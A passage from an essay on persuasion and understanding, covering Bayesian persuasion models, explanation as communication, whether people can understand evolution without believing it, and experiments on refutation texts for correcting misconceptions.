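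The adviser's best scheme is to recommend the moderate stock if exactly one of the two is moderate, and otherwise to pick one at random. The investor knows this and still very slightly prefers to follow the advice. Dughmi and Xu give the adviser's payoffs. The investor's payoffs come from adding up the nine equally likely pairs of stocks, ignoring the small amount by which a moderate return exceeds 1.

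| | No information | Adviser's best scheme | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average payoff (long term) | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Investor's average payoff (short term) | 1 | 1 | 13/9 |

Like the judge, the investor does no better by his own standard than if he had heard nothing. But if a high short-term return is a sign of an overvalued stock, as Dughmi and Xu suggest it might be, the adviser has steered him towards a better long-term investment than he would have chosen with all the facts. Whether the adviser has wronged him depends on whose idea of his interests we accept. We don't need to settle this to apply the accurate-belief and comprehension objectives, because they score what the investor believes or can explain, not what he buys.

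A speaker can also choose when to tell the truth. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models a company that may publish only true updates but controls how often it does so. Suppose its bad spells last a year on average and its good spells six months, so it is healthy 33% of the time. If it publishes updates at an average rate of four a year in good spells and one a year in bad spells, then by the paper's formulas, investors who go by the latest update will think it healthy 53% of the time.

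Investors will be right two thirds of the time, as often as if they had always assumed the worst. If the company published bad news any less often, they would do better to ignore its updates, so it publishes just enough bad news to keep them following. Gundogan and Bastopcu assume investors can only follow the latest update or ignore all updates, but they point out that investors who treated silence as a bad sign could do better and would be harder to persuade.

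### Teaching by example

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, built a model of teaching in which the speaker has an accurate-belief objective. A teacher knows which hypothesis h is correct and chooses examples, d, to show a learner. The learner knows that the teacher is trying to help. Two equations describe them:

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) = T(d | h) × P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) × P(h′)

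T(d | h) is the chance that the teacher shows d when h is correct, L(h | d) is the probability the learner gives to h after seeing d, and P(h) is the probability she gave h beforehand. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and Σ sums over every hypothesis h′ the learner considers. The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers convincing examples. At 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit h. As α grows, the teacher settles on the most convincing ones. Shafto and his co-authors set α to 1.

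Each equation contains the other's answer, so we have to solve them together. Suppose a learner wants to know whether an unfamiliar word means "dogs" or "pets", and thinks the two equally likely. There are a poodle, a terrier and a cat in the room, and the teacher points to the poodle. If the learner assumes the teacher picked at random from the animals the word covers, the chance of picking the poodle is 1 in 2 for "dogs" and 1 in 3 for "pets". Her probability for "dogs" is therefore 0.6.

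But a helpful teacher who meant "pets" would probably have pointed to the cat. The learner takes this into account, the teacher anticipates that she will, and so on. The probabilities stop changing when a teacher who means "pets" points to the cat two times in three. The learner's probability for "dogs" after seeing the poodle is then 0.75, which is higher than if she hadn't considered why the teacher chose the poodle.

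Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles. Teachers saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help a learner locate it. The model predicts that teachers will put two inside points in opposite corners and outside points close to the edge. Allowing for differences in area, 87% of the inside points fell in the corners and 97% of the outside points fell in the band nearest the rectangle. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, while learners who had chosen which points to ask about did not. These results support the model as an account of teaching simple rules with a single right answer, but most lessons are more complicated.

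The equations for teaching and for persuading differ only in who picks h and how. The model assumes that the teacher knows the right answer, but nothing in the mathematics requires h to be true. If h is false, the first equation selects the true examples that best support it. Someone who knows that the word means "pets" but wants the learner to think it means "dogs" will point to the poodle. The probability she gives to "dogs" then rises to 0.75, whereas it would have risen only to 0.6 if the poodle had been chosen at random. The same trust that helps her learn from an honest teacher makes a dishonest one more effective.

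### True information that leads to a worse choice

The judge could not do worse by listening because the odds she started with were right. The gambler with the two slot machines could, because her starting beliefs are wrong. She thinks the red machine returns 1 coin per play on average and the blue one 2, but she isn't certain of either figure. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both machines but ranks them correctly, so she plays the blue one.

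Someone now shows her a long and accurate record of payouts from the blue machine. Her estimate for it falls from 2 to 2/3, which is correct. Her estimate for the red machine stays at 1, so she switches to it and earns 1/2 instead of 2/3. Learning the truth about the blue machine has reduced her income by a quarter, even though her estimates are now much more accurate overall. The sum of their squared errors has fallen from about 2.03 to 0.25.

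The record can be short. If single payouts vary about as much as her uncertainty over each machine's average, and the payouts she sees average 2/3, then by Bayes' rule three plays lower her estimate for the blue machine to 1, the same as for the red one. A fourth lowers it to 0.93.

If the speaker wanted her to play the red machine, the record fully achieves a target-belief objective. It also does well on accurate belief, at least as measured by total error. She would get full marks on a comprehension test about the blue machine, but she would get wrong which machine pays more, a question she would have answered correctly before anyone told her anything. A speaker with a comprehension objective would have to show her both records to teach her that, and she would then go back to the blue machine.

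She can recover on her own if she keeps playing, because the red machine will soon pay less than she expects. Someone choosing an operation or a house can't count on such feedback.

Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study speakers and listeners who start with different beliefs, as the gambler and her informant do. In their example, a politician designs a trial of a policy, hoping the result will make a bureaucrat work harder on it. If they start with the same beliefs, no trial benefits her, because the bureaucrat's extra effort after good news does not make up for the effort lost after bad news. But if she is more optimistic than he is, she expects the full evidence to raise his opinion of the policy. People who sincerely disagree can therefore both welcome the same honest evidence, each expecting it to persuade the other.

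### Explanation as help for a listener

The Bayesian teacher's objective is for the learner to pick the right hypothesis, and it doesn't cover *why* something happened. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) start from "why" questions in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They treat an explanation as a message about causes from a speaker to a listener, and judge it by how much it helps the listener.

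In one of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she has just been in Rome. Bob knows that she would be tanned if she had visited a tanning salon, or if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon would produce the tan. Being in Rome caused the tan in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so Bob can conclude that Rome was sunny even though Alice never said so.

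This is the first of three steps. A literal listener rules out the possibilities in which the explanation would be false. A speaker then chooses the explanation that would lead this listener to the best action, minus a cost for long or difficult messages. Finally, a more sophisticated listener interprets the explanation by asking why the speaker chose it. The goodness of an explanation is

goodness = Σ π(a | m) × R(a) − Σ π₀(a) × R(a)

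Σ sums over the listener's possible actions. R(a) is what action a is worth to him, given how the world really is. π(a | m) is the chance he takes it after the explanation, and π₀(a) is the chance he would have taken it without one. A negative result means it would have been better not to explain.

Harding and colleagues use a house fire to show the difference between an informative explanation and a useful one. A thatched house burns down in a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, both together are needed, or either is enough. In fact both are needed. Alice can mention the thatch or the drought. Each answer is true and rules out one possibility, but only the one about thatch helps Bob decide whether to replace his roof.

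We can put numbers on this with their rule for a listener who usually picks the better option. If we set the parameter for his reliability to 1 and Bob takes Alice's words literally, he replaces the roof 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch, 58% after hearing about the drought, and 62% with no explanation. The true explanation about the drought therefore leaves him slightly worse off than no explanation, much like the gambler. This example depends on Bob making some mistakes, because if he always picked the better option, he would replace the roof whatever Alice said.

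Most people who ask "why" have no particular decision to make. For them, Harding and her co-authors propose a manipulation game, which is close to a comprehension test written as a formula. The listener names one thing to change, and the score is how often changing it would alter the outcome across the circumstances that might have held. In the tan example, suppose that Alice going to Rome, Rome being sunny and Alice going to the salon are independent and each have a probability of one half. Changing whether she went to the salon alters her tan in three cases out of four. Changing whether she went to Rome alters it in one case out of four, when Rome was sunny and she had skipped the salon. A listener who understands how tans come about should therefore name the salon, even though Rome was the cause on this occasion.

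The account makes precise the idea that people who understand something can say what would happen if things were different. It assumes a speaker who knows the facts and wants only to help, so it describes successful explanation and was not designed to detect a speaker like the prosecutor. Harding and her co-authors say later work could drop both assumptions.

### When the three objectives agree

The same message is best for all three objectives if three conditions hold. The chosen conclusion must be true. The listener must start from sensible beliefs and know how the speaker selects what to say. She must also accept the conclusion only for reasons that she could reproduce on a test of the subject. The three tutors who wrote the same paragraph about the tides had such a listener. Without the last condition, "every oceanographer agrees that it is the moon" becomes a very good message for the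 two belief objectives because it is short, true and convincing, but it leaves the listener as unable to explain the tides as Pritchard's learner was.

Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing a speaker's and listener's preferences closer together can reduce how much the speaker reveals, so roughly shared preferences do not guarantee full disclosure.

Understanding an AI system's reasons can also make decisions less accurate. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, model a decision-maker, such as a radiologist, who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation. The system may have detected something on the scan that she missed, or it may have weighed the same findings differently. If she sees its reasons, she will follow the recommendation when she has missed something, but often not when they only weigh the findings differently. If she sees only the recommendation,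 the chance that she missed something can be enough to make her follow it.

In their model, hiding the reasons can therefore make the system more persuasive. It can also make decisions more accurate when doctors worry about their reputations. Less skilled doctors reject good advice to look like skilled ones, who rely on their own judgement. Once skilled doctors are more willing to listen to the system, less skilled doctors can follow its advice without embarrassment. Li and colleagues derive this from assumptions and do not test it on doctors, but it is a clear case where a comprehension objective and an accurate-belief objective would lead to opposite designs.

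The comprehension score also raises a difficulty that the other two do not. The judge, the gambler and Bob each have a single set of probabilities for both what they have learned and what they think is true. The historian who teaches Ptolemy needs one set for where Mars really is and another for where it would be if Ptolemy were right, and a comprehension test on Ptolemy should draw only on the second. It is easy to model a listener who keeps the two sets apart, but the mathematics can't show whether real people can, especially when the account they are learning contradicts something they already believe.

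## Whether a person can understand a theory without believing it

Some biology students say they understand evolution but do not believe it. If they are right, a person can understand what a theory claims without thinking it is true, and a teacher can help students understand it without changing their beliefs. If understanding always led to belief, teaching for understanding would only be a slower way to persuade. The long dispute over teaching evolution, mostly in the United States, has produced evidence on this question and an argument about what teachers should aim for.

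### What the student would have to be able to do

In *Should Teachers Aim to Get Their Students to Believe Things?* (2017), the philosopher of education Harvey Siegel expects a student who understands a scientific theory to be able to explain it, apply it to new cases, and appreciate at least some of the evidence that makes it worth believing. Of these, appreciating the evidence comes closest to belief, but a person can do it without believing the theory, just as a juror can see why fingerprints count against a defendant and still think him innocent.

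In Siegel's example, a student believes that, according to evolutionary theory, new species usually form where populations live apart, but does not believe that they really do. The historian treats Ptolemy's claims about Mars in much the same way. So understanding a theory requires some beliefs, but only about what the theory claims.

Michael Hoffmann argued that schools aim at knowledge, that nobody can know something without believing it, and that schools must therefore aim to change beliefs. Ferreira, El-Hani and Silva-Filho (2016), in *Knowledge, Belief, and Science Education*, reply that this knowledge may be knowledge of what science claims. For example, someone can know a novelist's version of a historical event in detail and also know, from other sources, that the novelist made it up.

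Philosophers ask whether understanding requires truth and whether it requires belief. Truth matters for understanding the planets, but not for understanding a theory about them. A historian who teaches Ptolemy's astronomy understands the theory even though it is false. She can't use it to understand why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, because Ptolemy explained this with circles that do not exist. Mars seems to move backwards when the earth overtakes it.

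A person can also understand a religion without believing in it. Siegel mentions classes on world religions, where teachers want students to understand several traditions without adopting any of them. A student who is not a Muslim can explain why Muslims fast during Ramadan, and work out that a traveller may postpone the fast. Philosophers such as Baumberger, who think that understanding involves some commitment, can say that she is committed to an account of what Muslims believe. Believers may reply that she misses what the faith is like from the inside. She probably does, but she can understand the doctrine without that experience.

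Siegel's example from physics is weaker. Many students do well in exams on Newton's first law, which says that a moving object keeps moving in the same way until a force acts on it. In psychology experiments, the same students reveal that they think objects move in the direction they are pushed. Siegel counts this as understanding without belief. By his own standard, though, these students don't understand the law, because they cannot apply it to an unfamiliar case. A convincing example needs someone who can solve unfamiliar problems with the theory and still rejects it.

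### Adding six words to a survey question

The US National Science Foundation's survey of what Americans know about science includes the true-or-false statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people form opinions about science, put this statement to a national sample of 2,000 people, and 55% answered "true". When the statement began with "According to the theory of evolution", 81% did, as he reported on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project.

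In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan also gave people an 18-question test of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Among people with average scores, the less religious had about an 80% chance of answering "true" to the original statement, and the more religious about 30%. Religious people with better scores were no more likely to answer "true", and even those in the top 1% had about a 23% chance. People with scores that high usually solve a hard probability problem about cancer screening that the average person almost never gets right, so a lack of scientific ability doesn't explain their answer.

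With the added words, the difference between more and less religious people disappeared. Kahan concludes that the original statement measures cultural identity. A religious person who calls it false is expressing who she is, and the added words let her show what she knows without appearing to give up her faith. The National Science Foundation had also concluded that the statement did not measure understanding of science, but it backed away from that conclusion after objections.

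The jump from 55% to 81% suggests that about a quarter of American adults know what the theory claims about human origins but decline to assert it. It does not show that they understand evolution, because answering correctly requires little more than knowing what the word "evolution" refers to. Kahan concedes that the reworded question may be too easy. He adds that most people who accept evolution cannot give a passable account of natural selection, so they resemble Pritchard's learner, who took the moon's role in the tides on trust.

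If Kahan's explanation is right, belief is also harder to measure, because some people who answer "false" to show loyalty may privately think the statement is probably true. A researcher who asks people what they believe before and after a message might record a change in what they are willing to say rather than in what they believe.

The same problem arises with climate change. In Kahan's data, a liberal Democrat with an above-average science score has a 90% chance of saying that human activity is warming the earth, while a conservative Republican with the same score has a 13% chance. Kahan then wrote a test, described in *Constructing an "Ordinary climate science intelligence" assessment*, in which most questions began with a phrase such as "Climate scientists believe that". He found little disagreement between the political groups about what climate scientists know.

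Classroom research gives better evidence about people who understand more than a theory's main claim. Anton Lawson and William Worsnop taught evolution to high-school students and found that those with the strongest reasoning skills learned it best. Kahan reports that the students in this study who had rejected evolution beforehand were no more likely to accept it afterwards, even if they had learned it well. Several earlier studies of students also found no link between accepting evolution and being able to explain it.

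### Studies that do find a link

Weisberg, Landrum and colleagues (2018), in *No Missing Link*, thought that researchers had been too quick to dismiss knowledge as a factor in whether people accept evolution, because nobody had given a representative sample of Americans a detailed test on the subject. They asked 1,100 people about inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation. Each question asked what scientists think, so people who rejected the theory could still score well. They then asked how animals and plants came to exist, and offered four answers.

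| View of how animals and plants came to exist | Average score out of 26 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| They developed naturally, and God guided the process throughout | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| They developed naturally, under laws that God set up and then left alone | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| They developed entirely through natural processes | 15.2 | 4.5 |

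People who accepted more of the theory of evolution knew more about it. Each extra point on the knowledge test was associated with about 22% higher odds of choosing the fully natural account over creation. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after Weisberg and colleagues controlled for religion, politics, age, sex and education, though more weakly among religious people.

But the groups overlap considerably. A creationist one standard deviation above the creationist average scored 15.2, the same as the average person who thinks natural processes alone were responsible. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one creationist in six did better than that. Even the most accepting group averaged just under 60%, which Weisberg and colleagues treated as a fail, and 68% of people failed overall. More would have failed under the 70% threshold in their original plan, and they explained the change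 of threshold in an *Erratum*.

Part of the disagreement between Kahan and Weisberg and colleagues probably comes from the questions they asked. Weisberg and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which 52% of people rejected evolution when the question was about humans, but only 25% when it was about elephants. Their question left humans out and included several possible roles for God, so religious people who learned some biology could accept much of the theory without giving up their religion. Among the most religious people with high scores, 79% chose the view that God set up the laws of nature and then left them alone, compared with 24% of all respondents. Kahan's true-or-false statement about humans doesn't offer this option.

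The studies also tested different groups of people. Most earlier ones used students, and if students on the same course know similar amounts, a link between knowledge and acceptance is hard to detect. *Acceptance and knowledge of evolutionary theory among third-year university students in Spain* attributes part of the disagreement among studies to researchers using different questionnaires with different groups.

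The link may also be real but weak. *Understanding and acceptance of the theory of evolution in high school students*, a study in Mexico, found a correlation of 0.34, so differences in understanding account for about 12% of the variation in acceptance. Some students accepted the theory with little understanding of it, and others understood it well but accepted little of it. In the survey by Weisberg and colleagues, the four groups' views account for about 11% of the variation in scores. A small study could easily miss a link of this size.

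Kahan's claim that belief and understanding are completely uncorrelated is therefore too strong for the general public. His narrower claim still stands, that asking people whether they believe in evolution is a poor way to find out what they know. The comprehension objective depends only on the weaker claim that some people who understand a theory reject it, which is compatible with all of these studies.

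A tutor who taught only for understanding might still change some beliefs. Weisberg and colleagues cannot tell whether learning about evolution leads people to accept it or whether people who accept it try harder to learn about it. Some studies of college students found that acceptance rose with teaching, while others, like Lawson and Worsnop's, did not. Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with biology. *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, a large study of American college courses, reports that acceptance rose more where teachers used practices meant to reduce the conflict students see between evolution and religion.

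### What teachers should want

In 1997 the science educator Brian Alters argued that teachers should aim for students to believe in evolution. *The Goal of Evolution Instruction* (Cooper, 2001) sets out his case and replies to it. Alters compared a teacher who brings students to believe a well-supported theory with one who changes a student's belief that arsenic is healthy. Neither teacher is preaching, and what matters is the data and arguments behind the belief. Schools already teach that the earth goes round the sun and intend pupils to believe it.

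Cooper accepts that universal belief in evolution is a noble goal but doubts that teachers can reach it. Some students have a worldview in which the evidence is not the issue, and they will think a teacher who simply presents evolution as fact is preaching. He thinks it matters more that students learn how science works and can see the world from an evolutionary point of view, whether or not they adopt it.

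The arsenic example is persuasive largely because arsenic is dangerous. A student who could explain exactly how it poisons people, but did not believe the explanation, would be at risk. Few students come to harm by rejecting evolution, although *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education* argues that students must accept it to use it in their thinking outside class. The case for aiming at belief is strongest where people will act on what they believe, as with Ruth and Daniel's vaccine leaflet.

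Mike Smith, a science educator, and Siegel took a middle position in 2004. They made knowledge and understanding the main goals and held that belief may be desirable but should not be an explicit aim. If a student understood evolution and still rejected it, they thought the teacher should want her to believe that it is the best current scientific explanation, given the evidence.

That goal requires more than comprehension. A creationist might be able to describe the fossil and genetic evidence accurately, explain why biologists find it convincing, and still think it is weak. She would pass a comprehension test but not meet Smith and Siegel's goal, because she is mistaken about the strength of the evidence. Correcting that mistake is part of an accurate-belief objective.

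By 2016 Smith and Siegel had changed their position and argued that biology teachers' goals should include bringing students to believe, on the basis of the evidence, that evolutionary theory is at least approximately true. They also advised teachers to avoid the word "believe", because it means different things to different people. The teacher in their example leaves the goal of belief out of her letter to parents, who could fairly object to the omission.

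By contrast, Keith Taber, a professor of science education at Cambridge, argues in *Knowledge, beliefs and pedagogy* (2016) that good science teaching discourages belief in the ideas it teaches, and not only when the topic is evolution. In his view, scientific knowledge is always open to revision, so students should learn to use theories as tools and see why scientists value them. He thinks this would also make later lessons easier. Students who never believed that every chemical bond is either ionic or covalent would not have to unlearn it when they reached metals.

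Taber (2017), in *Beliefs and Science Education*, gives cases in which belief may have held scientists back. Chemists were confident that the "inert gases", such as helium and neon, could not react, which probably delayed the discovery that some of them do. Biologists took it as fact that information flows only from DNA to RNA, so they were slow to recognise that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA.

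Taber defines a belief as something a person takes to be true and certain. Few of his opponents want students to be that certain of anything. Kahan, for instance, says that scientists believe what the evidence supports and revise those beliefs as new evidence comes in. If belief comes in degrees, a teacher can hope that students will be very confident of evolution and still ready to change their minds. Taber allows that some scientific ideas are so successful that we might treat them as almost certain. He and Alters still disagree about whether a teacher should try to raise a student's confidence or let it follow from what the student has learned.

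### The mark of the indoctrinator

Religious parents who object to lessons on evolution often say schools are indoctrinating their children. Siegel agrees that this would be wrong if it were happening. He says teachers should not try to shape the content of students' beliefs directly, which he calls "the mark of the indoctrinator". He argues that what students believe must in the end be up to them, because teachers have to respect them as persons.

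Siegel's dispute with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which Ferreira and colleagues describe, clarifies what "directly" means. Goldman holds that the basic aim of education is true belief, and that critical thinking is valuable as a way to get it. Siegel replies that if true belief were enough, a school could use brainwashing to produce it. So a school can indoctrinate students even with truths. This is wrong because it produces a belief without giving the student a chance to weigh the reasons for it.

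Aiming at belief need not be indoctrination. Smith and Siegel returned to this question in *Must Evolution Education that Aims at Belief Be Indoctrinating?* (2019). A teacher can hope that students will accept evolution, show them the evidence, answer their objections and accept that some may still disagree. Another teacher might give lower marks to students who explain the theory perfectly but won't endorse it. Both teachers want students to hold the same belief, but the second tries to produce it through pressure that bypasses their judgement.

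Goldman reasonably objects that teachers can't give reasons for everything they say, because each reason would need another, so students have to take a great deal on trust. Siegel answers that students usually have independent reasons to trust a teacher, such as her qualifications. Ferreira and colleagues point out that students know about those qualifications only because other people have told them. They conclude that trusting testimony is a normal way to gain knowledge, but they still make understanding the goal of science teaching.

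Accepting a theory on trust isn't in itself indoctrination, since nearly everyone accepts the explanation of the tides that way. But a student who accepts evolution only on her teacher's word is in the same position as Pritchard's learner. Her belief would satisfy Goldman, but it wouldn't meet a comprehension objective.

### Why the same evidence can lead to different conclusions

Siegel gives several reasons why a student might understand the evidence for evolution but not believe the theory. The student may distrust science in general, or reject the assumptions that make this kind of evidence count. In Bayesian terms, this need not be a failure of reasoning, because a piece of evidence bears on a claim only through a person's other beliefs.

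Suppose Anna and Ben each think it 50% likely that their tap water is safe, and the water company announces that it is. They agree on how companies behave. An honest company makes such an announcement 80% of the time when the water is safe and 20% of the time when it is not. A dishonest company makes it only 20% of the time when the water is safe, because it sees no need to, and 60% of the time when the water is unsafe, to hide the problem. Anna thinks it 90% likely that the company is honest, and Ben 20%. By Bayes' rule, Anna's confidence that the water is safe rises to 76%, while Ben's falls to 38%. Both understood the announcement and neither made a mistake. A clearer announcement would not make them agree, although evidence about the company's honesty might.

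In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) use this kind of reasoning to explain reactions to a 2018 US Senate hearing. Christine Blasey Ford testified that Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her, and he denied it. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Afterwards 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed her and 74% of Republicans believed him.

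In their simple model, a background belief, such as whether a witness is reliable, connects the evidence to the claim in dispute. After both people have seen the evidence, their gap on the claim equals their gap on the background belief multiplied by how much that belief matters to the claim. Suppose the claim is 90% likely if the witness is reliable and 40% likely if not, a difference of 50 points. If one person now thinks the witness is 90% likely to be reliable and the other thinks 30%, a gap of 60 points, they will be 30 points apart on the claim.

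Freeborn and colleagues infer that people should agree on background beliefs before they argue about evidence. Their claim that narrowing the initial gap on the background belief always narrows the final disagreement in proportion is too strong. If the evidence favours the witness by nine to one, people who start at 90% and 50% end up about 9 points apart on her reliability, while people who start closer together, at 50% and 20%, end up about 21 points apart. The inference is safer when both people move towards each other from where they began.

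To test the idea, Freeborn and colleagues used 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes her mind awards a mark called a delta to the reply that persuaded her. A language model sorted the replies by strategy, and the researchers checked which strategies went with a delta. Conceding a point was the best predictor of success, followed by showing empathy. Challenging the poster's assumptions and changing the subject predicted failure, as did using logic and evidence, though more weakly.

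One poster argued that a well-paid, unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. An unsuccessful reply began by telling him what was wrong with his thinking. The successful reply began by agreeing that he was right up to a point, and that going from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make anyone happier. It then argued that money matters less after that.

These results fit the theory but don't establish it. The researchers checked only 200 of the model's labels by hand, and they did not control for the topic or the length of replies. Polite people may simply be more persuasive. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their minds, so it is a poor guide to arguments about religion or politics. A delta records only that a poster's view changed, not whether the poster understood the argument. A poster won over by a friendly concession may be unable to explain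 the argument that followed it, and one who understands every reply may award no delta.

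## Refutation texts and teaching that sets out to change beliefs

Many people think that summer is hot because the earth is closest to the sun then. A teacher who wants them to understand the real cause of the seasons has to address this idea, even if she doesn't mind what they believe afterwards, because they will use it to interpret whatever she tells them. If she explains that the northern half of the earth tilts towards the sun in June, they may conclude that it is warmer because it is nearer. The tilt does bring it nearer, but only by a few thousand kilometres out of about 150 million, too little to noticeably affect the temperature.

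A misconception is a mistaken idea that a learner already holds and that competes with what the teacher says. Educational researchers have spent more than forty years looking for ways to correct misconceptions. Many say openly that they want to change what students believe, and one of their best-tested methods looks a lot like persuasion.

### What it takes to give up an idea

Posner, Strike and colleagues, in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, a paper from 1982, borrowed a model from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had argued that scientists normally work within a set of central commitments, and replace them only when those commitments leave too many problems unsolved. Posner and colleagues thought that students do much the same. Sometimes students can fit new information into the ideas they already have. Often, though, those ideas can't cope, and students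 have to replace or reorganise them, a process now usually known as conceptual change. The paper gives four conditions for it:

- Dissatisfaction: the student has lost faith in her present idea, usually because it leaves puzzles that she can't solve.
- Intelligibility: she can make sense of the new idea, well enough to explore what would follow from it.
- Plausibility: the new idea looks as if it could be true, because it fits with other things she knows and seems able to solve the old puzzles.
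- Fruitfulness: the new idea promises to explain more than the old one did and to open up new questions.

A student finds the tilt account of the seasons intelligible if she comprehends it well enough to work out that the North Pole has daylight round the clock in June. Plausibility is a matter of belief, since it depends on whether she thinks a change in the angle of sunlight could turn winter into summer. Posner and colleagues include both comprehension and belief when they describe learning as "coming to comprehend and accept ideas", and they insist that intelligibility is necessary but not sufficient for conceptual change.

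They illustrated the model with interviews about Einstein's special theory of relativity, with students who had just finished a unit on it in an introductory college physics course. In one problem, the theory predicts that two clocks will show different times. A student the paper calls CP objected that time "only goes at one rate, right?" Even after reading an explanation of the prediction, she would not give up the idea of absolute time. She compared the clock readings to potential energy, which depends on where we decide to put zero.

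CP's comparison let her keep both the theory's results and her belief, but it misrepresents the theory. According to relativity, two clocks that part and meet again can show different times, and no choice of zero would produce that difference. The historian who teaches Ptolemy's system can keep it apart from her own view of the planets, but CP couldn't do this with Einstein's theory, and her belief limited how well she understood it. So even a speaker who cares only about comprehension may have a reason to discuss what the listener believes.

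Another student, HU, had the opposite problem. He found relativity plausible without fully understanding it. He accepted the theory because it correctly predicts how long short-lived particles called mesons survive at high speed, telling the interviewer, "I'm game!" But he wrongly concluded from it that two cameras passing each other would photograph the same clocks at the same instant and record different times.

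Posner and colleagues doubted that facts that contradict a belief change many minds. Suppose a student who thinks the earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons hears that Australia has its summer in December. If she were right, both halves of the earth would have summer at the same time. The paper lists several ways to avoid concluding that the idea is wrong. She could question how anyone knows this, or decide that it has no bearing on her idea because Australia is a hot country. She could keep school science separate from real life. Or she could fit the fact into her idea by supposing that the southern half of the earth is closer to the sun in December. Changing her basic idea is the hardest response and, in their view, the least likely.

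Their model also raises a problem for physics teachers. Einstein was drawn to simple, natural theories, and students who don't share this standard lack one of his main reasons for accepting relativity. If they accept it anyway, they may be relying only on the authority of the instructor or the textbook. Posner and colleagues asked, without answering, whether science courses should try to produce conceptual change or merely help students make sense of new theories. They had not yet tested whether teaching based on their model works.

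### Two texts about the seasons

Writers can build some of the four conditions into a short text. In a refutation text, the writer states a misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account. In an expository text, the writer gives the correct account without mentioning the misconception. These two examples are about the seasons:

| Part | Refutation text | Expository text |
|---|---|---|
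| Misconception | Many people think that summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. | None |
| Refutation | This is wrong. The earth is closest to the sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. | None |
| Explanation | The seasons come from the tilt of the earth's axis. In June the northern half leans towards the sun, so the sun climbs higher in the sky, its light strikes the ground more directly, and the days are longer. In December the northern half leans away, and the southern half has its summer. | Identical to the refutation text |

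The first two parts of the refutation text are meant to make readers dissatisfied with the distance idea, and the explanation is meant to make the tilt idea intelligible. Neither text does much to make the tilt idea plausible, so a reader who doubts that a change of angle could matter so much has to take the writer's word for it.

Comparing the two texts is not quite fair, because only readers of the refutation text learn about January. A careful experimenter would add the date to the expository text as a plain fact, so that the texts differed only in whether the writer names and rejects the misconception.

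### Why naming the mistake might help

Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, explain the benefit of refutation with a model that Panayiota Kendeou and her colleagues developed, the Knowledge Revision Components framework. Applied to the seasons, it works like this:

1. The reader has the distance idea in long-term memory. The model assumes that nothing can erase it.
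2. The writer mentions the idea, and this brings it to mind.
3. The correction follows at once, while the old idea is still active. Both ideas are now in working memory, the small store of information that a person can use at one time.
4. With the two side by side, the reader can notice that they conflict.
5. The explanation connects the tilt idea to what she already knows about summer, such as the long days and the high sun. These connections make it easier to recall.
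6. The next time she wonders why summer is hot, both ideas compete for her attention. If the tilt idea wins, she has revised her knowledge.

A reader of the expository text may never think about distance. She can learn the tilt explanation and keep her old idea without noticing that they conflict, and when a friend asks her about summer a month later, the older, more familiar idea may come to mind first.

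If the old idea survives, we should expect some people to return to it. Posner and colleagues treat learning as a rational judgement about evidence, whereas Kendeou's model is about which idea comes to mind most easily. A reader can recall the tilt account first because the writer explained it clearly, without having weighed any evidence for it.

### What the experiments found

Schroeder and Kucera pooled 44 comparisons, involving 3,869 people, between a refutation text and other teaching material on the same topic, mostly expository texts. The average difference favored refutation texts, with a Hedges' g of 0.41. Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group.

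Only five of the 44 comparisons favoured the other material. The advantage of refutation texts was about the same on the day of reading and up to a month later, though only two comparisons tested a longer delay. Thirty of the 44 used university students, so the results are weaker evidence about children.

The true effect may be smaller. Dissertations showed an average effect of 0.11, against 0.45 for journal articles, as we would expect if researchers published successes more often than failures. A standard statistical correction for missing studies reduced the overall figure to 0.28. Schroeder and Kucera concluded that publication bias was not a serious problem because refutation still had a positive effect after the correction.

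In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) report a larger analysis, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. It covers 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, and 10,265 people. Compared with other texts, refutation texts raised what they call accurate beliefs by 0.37 and lowered inaccurate beliefs by 0.38. The results of published and unpublished studies did not differ significantly. The two reviews probably share many experiments, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

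Results from individual studies vary more than these averages suggest. For accurate beliefs, Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.53 and 1.26, so in some settings the expository text may well do better. They examined 26 features of the studies, including the subject, the reader's age and the length of the texts, but none explained the variation. They also tested whether refutation texts work because they are better written. A computer program scored the texts on qualities such as how far ideas carry over from one sentence to the next, and these scores did not predict the effect either.

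### Belief or comprehension?

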